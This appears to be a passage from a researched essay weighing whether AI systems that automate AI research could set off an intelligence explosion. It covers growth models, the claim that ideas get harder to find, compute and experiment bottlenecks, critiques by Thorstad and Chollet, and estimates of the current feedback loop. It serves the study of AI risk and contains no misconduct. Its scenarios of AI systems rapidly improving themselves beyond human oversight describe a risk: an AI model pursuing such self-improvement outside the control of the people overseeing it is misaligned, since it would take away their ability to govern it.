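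Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried this on a network of 150 common English nouns. The links were random at first, and visitors to the website moved from each noun to the available one that seemed most closely related. The strongest links soon came to resemble ordinary word associations. The experiment showed that a network can learn from its users without anyone designing the result. However, the network fell far short of superhuman intelligence, because it learned only associations that almost every visitor already knew.

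Heylighen later argued that superhuman intelligence would arise in the whole network of people and machines rather than in a single AI system. In his theory, people supply the goals by bringing their problems to the network. The network then passes each problem on to whoever or whatever can solve the next part. This answers one objection, that a network has no goals of its own, but leaves open what happens when users have incompatible goals.

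### The argument for a plural explosion

The idea has returned now that AI systems can take part in the network as well as carry its messages. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a Google research team, reject the picture of "a single, titanic mind" that improves itself until it has absorbed all thought. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent that faced a hard problem could make copies of itself, give them different parts, let them argue and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its own part. Evans and his colleagues compare the resulting growth of intelligence to that of a city.

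Their most direct evidence comes from reasoning models, AI systems that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas had co-written a study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which found that the chains read like debates between several voices that question and correct one another. The researchers strengthened this conversational pattern and concluded from its effect on accuracy that it causes the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to debate, and the pattern also increased when developers trained simpler models with rewards only for correct answers.

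Evans and colleagues also argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of society rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence, they write, increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. Large language models continue the series because they learn from the written record of this cooperation.

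The debates in the first study support the idea that disagreement improves reasoning, but because they take place inside one model, they don't show that the disagreeing minds have to be separate. A company that built one dominant system could give it internal debates too, and Good's argument would still apply to that system. The claim about primates is disputed. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

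The history of writing and institutions is stronger evidence, since no individual could run a modern economy or invent all of physics, but those changes took centuries. Evans and colleagues write that the intelligence explosion "is already here", yet they don't estimate how fast it is going or say what would speed it up. The definition Chan and colleagues use requires years of AI progress to be compressed into months, which the historical argument doesn't imply. The claim by Evans and colleagues is therefore mainly about what form an explosion would take, and it is compatible with a fast explosion, a slow one or none.

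It still makes a practical difference, because if the intelligence is spread across many systems and people, safety depends on the rules under which they interact as well as on the character of each system. Evans and colleagues propose AI institutions modelled on courts and markets, in which a government's AI systems and those of companies audit each other. The two pictures can also overlap. The 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues describe would be as numerous as a society, but they might all be copies of one model controlled by a single company.

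### What connections alone don't provide

To learn, a system must be able to tell better results from worse ones and change itself accordingly. The brain has mechanisms for this, and so does the software that trains AI models. A telephone network connects billions of people but does not become better at anything as they talk. The Internet's basic equipment likewise only delivers data, without checking whether it is true.

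Heylighen's rule fills part of this gap, but it rewards links for being popular, and popular links may lead to mistakes. The recommendation systems of social media companies learn from billions of users in a similar way. Many of them aim to keep people watching or clicking, because that earns money. A network can therefore learn a great deal without getting better at solving its users' problems if someone has given it a different goal.

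Combining opinions can make a group more or less accurate than its members. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will then be right about 98% of the time. But if they all copy the same source, the vote will be right only 60% of the time, the same as one person. And if each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of independent voters will be wrong about 98% of the time.

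The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If a thousand agents are copies of one model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The debates inside reasoning models suggest that a single system can still catch some of its errors by arguing with itself. But arguing can't supply a fact that all the copies lack, so at some point the group needs an experiment, an outside expert or a different model.

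### Distance and speed

A mind that spans the planet also has to wait for its own messages. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal needs

20,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.1 s,

or 100 milliseconds, to get halfway round the Earth. Routers and indirect cable routes add to this. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres per second crosses 15 cm of brain in 15 milliseconds, and light crosses a 200-metre link in a data centre in one microsecond. The worldwide connection is therefore about seven times slower than the one in the brain and 100,000 times slower than the one in the data centre.

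In the paper he presented at the symposium, Moravec observed that if thought speeds up while messages still travel at the speed of light, fixed places seem to move farther apart. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, the 100-millisecond delay would feel like 28 hours, and a reply would seem to take more than two days. Such a mind would probably work as many local minds that exchanged occasional messages. Stoker's plan for Mars also divided work by location. Controllers on Earth could direct a rover's general survey despite the long signal delay, but the detailed fieldwork would need an operator at a base on Mars.

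The more often the parts need to communicate, the more the delay matters. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, each by a different person who thinks for one minute and sends the result halfway round the world. The thinking takes almost 17 hours, and travel through the fibre adds 100 seconds. If AI agents take a tenth of a second for each step, thinking and travel take 100 seconds each, so moving all the agents into one data centre would halve the total time. A problem that divides into independent parts would be slowed much less, because the agents could work for hours before comparing results.

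### Training a model across the internet

Training is a demanding test because the computers normally have to combine their results after every step. A model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending an update of that size over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so in a run of 100,000 steps the transfers alone would take more than three and a half years.

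Developers get around this by letting each site train independently for many steps before exchanging a heavily compressed summary of what changed. If the sites communicated every hundred steps and compressed each update a hundredfold, the same transfers would take a little over three hours. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used infrequent exchanges of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, with participants who could join or leave during the run.

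That is a sevenfold increase in size in about 16 months, and it shows that slow connections don't rule out training a fairly large model. The model was still far from the frontier. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which gives 4.8 × 10²³ calculations for Covenant-72B. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about 40 times higher. The participants also needed powerful data-centre hardware, so the run did not draw on idle laptops and phones. Training across a network can produce a mind without one central owner, but the finished model can still run in a single building.

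### Markets and sciences as slow minds

A defender of the network claim can reply that speed is the wrong test. Markets and sciences respond far more slowly than any person, yet they achieve things that none of their members could. If frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises and people in Japan drink a little less coffee, though few of them have heard about the frost. A scientific theory may take decades to be accepted, but it can draw on more observations than anyone could make in a lifetime. By Chalmers's standard, which judges intelligence by behaviour, science might already count as more intelligent than any human.

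This answers the objection about delay well, but it doesn't show that connection alone is enough, because markets and sciences also have ways of correcting errors. Firms that misjudge what people want lose money, and theories lose support when experiments contradict them. Where these corrections fail, as in a financial bubble or a field that never repeats its experiments, thousands of connected people can share the same error for years.

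The reply also makes the network claim less dramatic. If science is already a superhuman intelligence, one has existed for centuries without a sudden break in human affairs, and a singularity would need a network that improves much faster than science has. The obvious way to speed up the network is to replace its slowest members, the people, with AI agents. But once the members think in fractions of a second, distance delays their work more than it delays that of human scientists, so those that must communicate constantly work faster in the same data centre. A society of AI agents could therefore be plural, as Evans and colleagues expect, and still do most of its fastest thinking in a few buildings owned by a few companies.

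## The case against an intelligence explosion

Even if AI systems design better AI systems, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Each improvement may be smaller than the one before, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains. Sceptics give several reasons to expect this, and economists have measured one of them across a range of industries.

### Ideas get harder to find

Early researchers in a field tend to make the easy discoveries and leave the hard ones to their successors. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures the strength of this effect. It treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. If research productivity never changed, the same number of researchers could keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

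In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of people the money could have hired at that income, so less talented researchers count for less because they earn less.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. They added up the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. The result depends on which spending counts as chip research, but even the most conservative measure shows an eightfold fall. Other fields show the same pattern.

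| What they studied | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
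| Sales growth of 149 listed US firms | 1980–2015 | 14 | 40 |

The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one in 2006. Ideas can therefore get easier to find for a while in a young field, and AI research may still be in such a period. According to the blog Nintil, a later study that applied the same method outside the United States also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

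Defenders of the explosion can accept all of this and reply that automated researchers would multiply much faster than human ones. In the chip figures, an 18-fold rise in effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling made the next about 14% harder. If AI software followed the same pattern, and each doubling of its efficiency also doubled the automated workforce, each doubling would take 1.14 ÷ 2, or 57%, as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the second would take about seven months and the third about four. Progress would accelerate even as ideas got harder to find, and it would slow down only if each doubling made the next more than twice as hard.

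The chip industry took 43 years to expand its research effort 18-fold. If prices fell at the rates Chan and colleagues cite, which include the effect of cheaper hardware, an automated workforce on a fixed budget would grow 18-fold in 5 to 16 months.

The reply has two weak points. Improving AI software may get harder much faster than improving chips did, and copies of one system may be less useful than an equal number of different people. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the intelligence explosion against recent critics, and a reader of its online announcement raised the second point, objecting that every copy of an AI has the same ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary engineer called Ava. Each new copy of Ava would be as good as the first and could retrain and develop her own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has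 to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench all her blind spots. The objection is therefore most serious at the scale an explosion requires, with millions of copies.

### The slowest step sets the pace

Fast researchers still have to wait for anything they can't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 on reading, thinking and programming and 10 on waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. It has become ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI's thinking will shorten it unless that improvement changes the experiments too. In general,

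speed-up = 1 ÷ (slow share + fast share ÷ s),

where s is how many times faster the fast share becomes. With shares of 10% and 90%, making the fast part 10 times faster speeds up the whole 5.3 times. Making it 100 times faster gives 9.2, and 1,000 times gives 9.9. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses a version of it from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues to argue that a single stubborn process could hold back self-improvement.

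Experiments are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Developers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and their chips limit how often they can do so. Chan and colleagues think much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs to remain useful. If they must, the limited data suggest that software advances alone cannot cause an explosion. If small experiments predict large results well enough, researchers can run many more of them on the same chips. The evidence so far is mixed.

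Long training runs could also slow an intelligence explosion, because a three-month run delays a brilliant researcher as much as a mediocre one. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time these workarounds can save.

Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of Internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can produce their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. AI research suits this method because an agent can change software and measure the effect, whereas in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow.

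Chip factories need minerals, machinery and power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that the processes that supply all these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to a fast explosion driven by hardware, but a much weaker one to an explosion driven by software.

Human judgement might be the hardest step to remove. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI agents might lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. A few experienced people would then have to choose among the proposals of millions of agents. Even if the agents had good taste, a company might deliberately accept the delay of having a person approve the riskiest steps.

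Defenders reply that the slow share need not stay at 10%. If AI systems reduce it to 5%, the maximum speed-up rises to 20-fold, and at 1% to 100-fold. Researchers can also cut the 10 days of waiting to five if more careful planning lets them learn as much from half as many experiments. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. However, they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much these would slow the rest.

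A tenfold limit would also allow a great deal of change, since a year of progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. The slowest-step argument is therefore much stronger against unlimited acceleration than against a large, temporary one. The argument gains strength when combined with the economists' finding that ideas keep getting harder to find, because once the pace has reached its maximum, better AI can't offset that difficulty and progress slows again.

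### Whether intelligence is one quantity

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, has a more basic objection. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he denied that intelligence is a property of a brain that engineers could keep raising by redesigning it. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does.

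Chollet pointed out that the human brain has built-in assumptions about having hands that grab and eyes that move, which it needs to control a human body, according to Mind Matters (2018). Culture matters at least as much. A child with Einstein's brain born 20,000 years ago could not have discovered relativity, because nobody had yet developed the mathematics or done the experiments it depends on. If most of what people call intelligence lies outside the brain, building a better brain removes only one limit, and perhaps not the most important one. Chollet therefore expected AI and civilisation to advance together at a linear pace, as he thought science had, Mind Matters reports.

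In a later podcast clip, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet said he doubted the explosion partly because the idea relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. In 2019 he proposed his own definition, which Thorstad cites as one way to quantify intelligence. It measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, how much experience it received and how far it had to generalise. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

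This definition somewhat weakens the original objection. Engineers can measure how efficiently a system learns and try to improve it, and a system that learned faster might help them do so. Chollet could still reply that even a very efficient learner needs something to learn from, and its surroundings might not provide that fast enough.

His emphasis on environment also can't explain why species differ so much. A chimpanzee raised in a human family hears the same language as the children but never learns to do science, so brains must make a large difference too. And AI systems start inside human culture, since developers train them on its written record and give them computers, colleagues and tools.

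Chollet's essay also drew on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A good reply, from the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, is that this average includes completely random universes, where no method works, while a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in ours.

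The objection that abilities are too uneven to rank on one scale is harder to dismiss. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellent results on one kind of task don't guarantee ability elsewhere. Chalmers's version of the argument for a single capacity can withstand this objection, but the explosion might then remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI systems that rapidly improve at research benchmarks but not at most economically valuable work. Systems might even improve rapidly at only some kinds of algorithm design, and lack of progress on the others could stall the self-improvement loop.

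*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts that the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked why the human level should be a special threshold. The human level has no special place on a scale of possible minds, but it matters for how research is organised. Once AI systems can do everything human researchers do, the size of the workforce depends on computing power rather than on how many qualified people a company can hire. This change may come gradually, since AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

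### Physical limits

Computing power cannot grow forever in a world with finite resources, and it is already close to some limits. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Smaller ones are hard to manufacture, and quantum effects begin to interfere with them. Packing transistors more densely also increases the energy flowing through a circuit, which can make it overheat. Each new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

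How much these limits matter depends on what kind of explosion is meant. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound. Any finite bound rules out singular growth, but if the bound is high enough, AI systems could still go from the human level to far beyond it.

There are good reasons to think that machine intelligence well above the human level is physically possible. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Chips could also become far more efficient in principle. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. The physical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a calculation that erased a thousand bits would need at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules.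 That would allow a more than 200,000-fold improvement, though nobody knows how to build such a chip.

Better learning methods also seem possible. By common estimates, a child hears on the order of a hundred million words by age thirteen, while Covenant-72B trained on roughly ten thousand times as much text. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because children also learn from sight and touch and start with what evolution has built into their brains, as Chollet stresses.

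A distant ceiling doesn't guarantee rapid progress towards it, because developers have limited money, electricity and time in any given year. If they rely on software alone, they also face an unknown limit on how much ability they can get from existing chips. Ten more doublings of efficiency would let the same chips do about a thousand times as much work. If only two were possible, the gain would be fourfold and any explosion would probably end early. A ceiling therefore affects how far an explosion could go more than whether one could start, and Cunningham and colleagues regard even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration as notable.

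### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, brings most of these arguments together in one of the most detailed published critiques. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. He attacks the idea that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He gives five reasons for doubt:

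1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Resources and physical laws limit growth.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacities that produce it.

His first reason is that those who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof and must give strong evidence for their growth rates, because such growth is so unusual. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Showing that an explosion is physically possible is not enough, he argues, and people should consider it unlikely until somebody supplies that evidence.

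This is a fair demand to make of Bostrom's model, but a weaker prediction, such as Chan and colleagues', needs less support. Both sides also have historical precedents. Thorstad points out that world population growth looked hyperbolic and then slowed, but judging by Kremer's data, it had accelerated for a very long time before that.

For his fifth reason, Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

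The result depends heavily on the scale. Thompson and colleagues used Elo ratings for chess and Go, and a linear rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises the problem of scale against people who predict exponential growth in intelligence, but the problem applies equally to a sceptic who relies on Elo ratings. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential gains. One candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that in AI research this length rose from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in 2026. It is still open to dispute whether a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

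Thorstad also makes three objections to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. First, one example from a single moment can't show that gains will stay proportionate over many generations of machines. Second, the example comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Third, Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. These objections are convincing, though they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false.

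Thorstad divides Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible but too weak to support his conclusion. For example, an AI might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. Others, such as the suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough, only restate the hope that an explosion will happen. The third group relies on Moore's law, which Bostrom uses to suggest that a system could double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so that recalcitrance would fall as the system improves. Thorstad answers that intelligence did not double along with hardware, and that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold.

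The second half of that answer is weaker than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for each doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold. Effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If transistors were a good measure of intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as fast as Bostrom supposed. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and the choice of scale matters most for that claim.

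Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer critics such as Thorstad by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue has better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when rapid growth would follow. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics, calling the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

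Thorstad's paper is less effective against these more modest predictions. He accepts that research productivity may hold steady or even rise at first, and that rising difficulty may not seriously hinder progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections apply mainly to growth over many orders of magnitude, but an AI system could become dangerous or transform research well before growing that much.

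## Does AI research speed up faster than it gets harder?

An automated workforce would grow as AI improved, but further improvements would become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect outweighs the second. Researchers compare the two using an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### A model with two exponents

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If developers find a way to do this with half as much compute, A doubles. Let E stand for research labour. Software then improves at the rate

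dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β, which is easier to interpret. The exponent λ measures the returns to more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of software improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve.

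A team of fixed size therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Companies have so far made up for the slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Under full automation, E is proportional to A, because doubling the software's running efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this condition as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so the model describes a phase of growth but not how that phase ends.

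Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. When a technology grows at a steady percentage rate, E^λ must be growing at the same rate as A^β, so r equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of the labour behind it. If software quality doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. Bloom and colleagues' chip figures would give about 5, although they measure research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

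### Estimates from three fields of AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used this kind of reasoning to argue that full automation could set off an explosion through software alone. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a slowdown.

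The intervals are wide partly because nobody has a good record of how much labour went into each field. Ho and Whitfill count the different authors who published papers in it, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. Leaving them out doesn't affect the estimate of r if their numbers grew at the same rate as the field's own, since r depends only on growth rates. But if the count of authors doubled every two years while the true research effort doubled every year, the estimate of r would be twice as high as it should be. Including too many people can cause an error in either direction, and paper counts also leave out much of what passes between universities and companies.

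Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. This λ is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. The most likely explanation is that the researchers also had more and more compute, and the estimate of λ includes its effect. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear. However, steady growth is enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ might come with a lower β.

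### Nine doublings

Chan and colleagues use the average values to work out how fast progress could accelerate. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software advances currently take to halve the compute needed for training. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Together the nine take

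4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The pace at the end is about 11 times the pace at the start.

A modest change in the exponents changes the outcome a lot. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the ninth takes more than 13 months.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Final pace compared with the first |
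|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 40.5 months | The same |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | 75 months | 29% |

Software ends up 512 times better in every row. Even in the last row, which has no explosion, automated researchers get there in a little over six years. In the first row, the final 12 of the 17 months contain nearly three years of progress at today's pace. That is close to a separate forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

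The ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, but the rate of acceleration depends on their difference. If λ and β were both halved, r would stay at 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress would then become ten times faster only after 17 doublings, or about 32 months. By then software would have to improve 130,000-fold, which may be more than existing chips allow.

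The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate that training efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling took that long, all nine would take 29 months. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which leaves out any jump in speed when millions of automated researchers join the thousands of people now doing the work.

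The calculation also assumes that r stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues explain how an acceleration could instead end as a brief "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute to almost nothing, the total falls by no more than half, so efficiency doubles at most once instead of nine times. Some software also has little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

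### What growing compute may have hidden

The estimates of r come from years in which developers used more and more compute, which may have made software progress look greater than it was. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If training runs had stayed small, it would have looked like a much smaller advance.

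Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case of this with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If compute stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Under this formula, automated researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. A more hopeful interpretation is that researchers looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and that they might find other methods if compute stopped growing.

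Existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently developers can run them. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training or to the tools a model uses, and including these could raise r.

Finally, economists have tested the model on technologies that grew by a few per cent a year. An explosion would involve much faster growth and far more researchers than any of these cases. At the extreme, the equation implies that infinite labour would produce infinite progress instantly, which is impossible because some steps have to follow others.

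### Compute as a second input

According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI devoted only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The basic model ignores the compute that experiments need. This omission may not matter much if automated researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, but otherwise each additional researcher will contribute less and less.

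*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* explores the second possibility with a standard formula from economics. If labour (L) and compute (C) have equal weight and both start at 1, the formula is

pace = (½ × L^(−0.2) + ½ × C^(−0.2))^(−5).

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times faster, and a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times faster. Unlimited labour would make progress at most 32 times faster than today, in line with the post's figure of about 30. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 11 days.

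The limit depends almost entirely on the exponent −0.2, which expresses how poorly labour substitutes for compute. An exponent of −1, with the outer exponent changed to match, would limit the speed-up to a factor of two. A positive exponent would remove the limit. The post quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of the exponent.

A reader's comment on that post pointed to some indirect evidence from history. The ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were poor substitutes, whichever was scarcer should have nearly halted progress, and this didn't happen. The post's author accepted that this makes a strong bottleneck less likely, but he thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown enormously along with total compute, so the number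 of such experiments a company can run may have changed much less.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the relationship directly in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* If researchers can easily replace compute, companies should shift towards whichever becomes relatively cheaper. If they can't, companies should keep roughly the same mix and pay the higher price. Whitfill and Wu therefore used changes in relative prices to estimate how far one can substitute for the other.

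Their limited data are the basis for the view that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Whether better software removes the bottleneck depends on how large experiments need to be. If they can stay the same size, a twofold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. But the same gain also makes the largest training runs twice as powerful. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of such a run, researchers can still run only as many as before.

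A company could settle much of this debate by giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill also conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further analysis of old data. Human teams are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

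### The loop at its present strength

Chan and colleagues' 17-month period begins only after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They use a different measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They base their test on how much one more point raises research productivity.

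They need three numbers. The first is r, which they put at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort devoted to improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of software on capability. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The third is the effect of capability on research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

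With r at 1, a company must double its research effort each time it doubles the quality of its software, or progress will slow. The 4.5 points gained from one doubling must therefore make research twice as productive, so each point must raise research productivity by slightly more than 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of software would raise research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such an acceleration has not begun.

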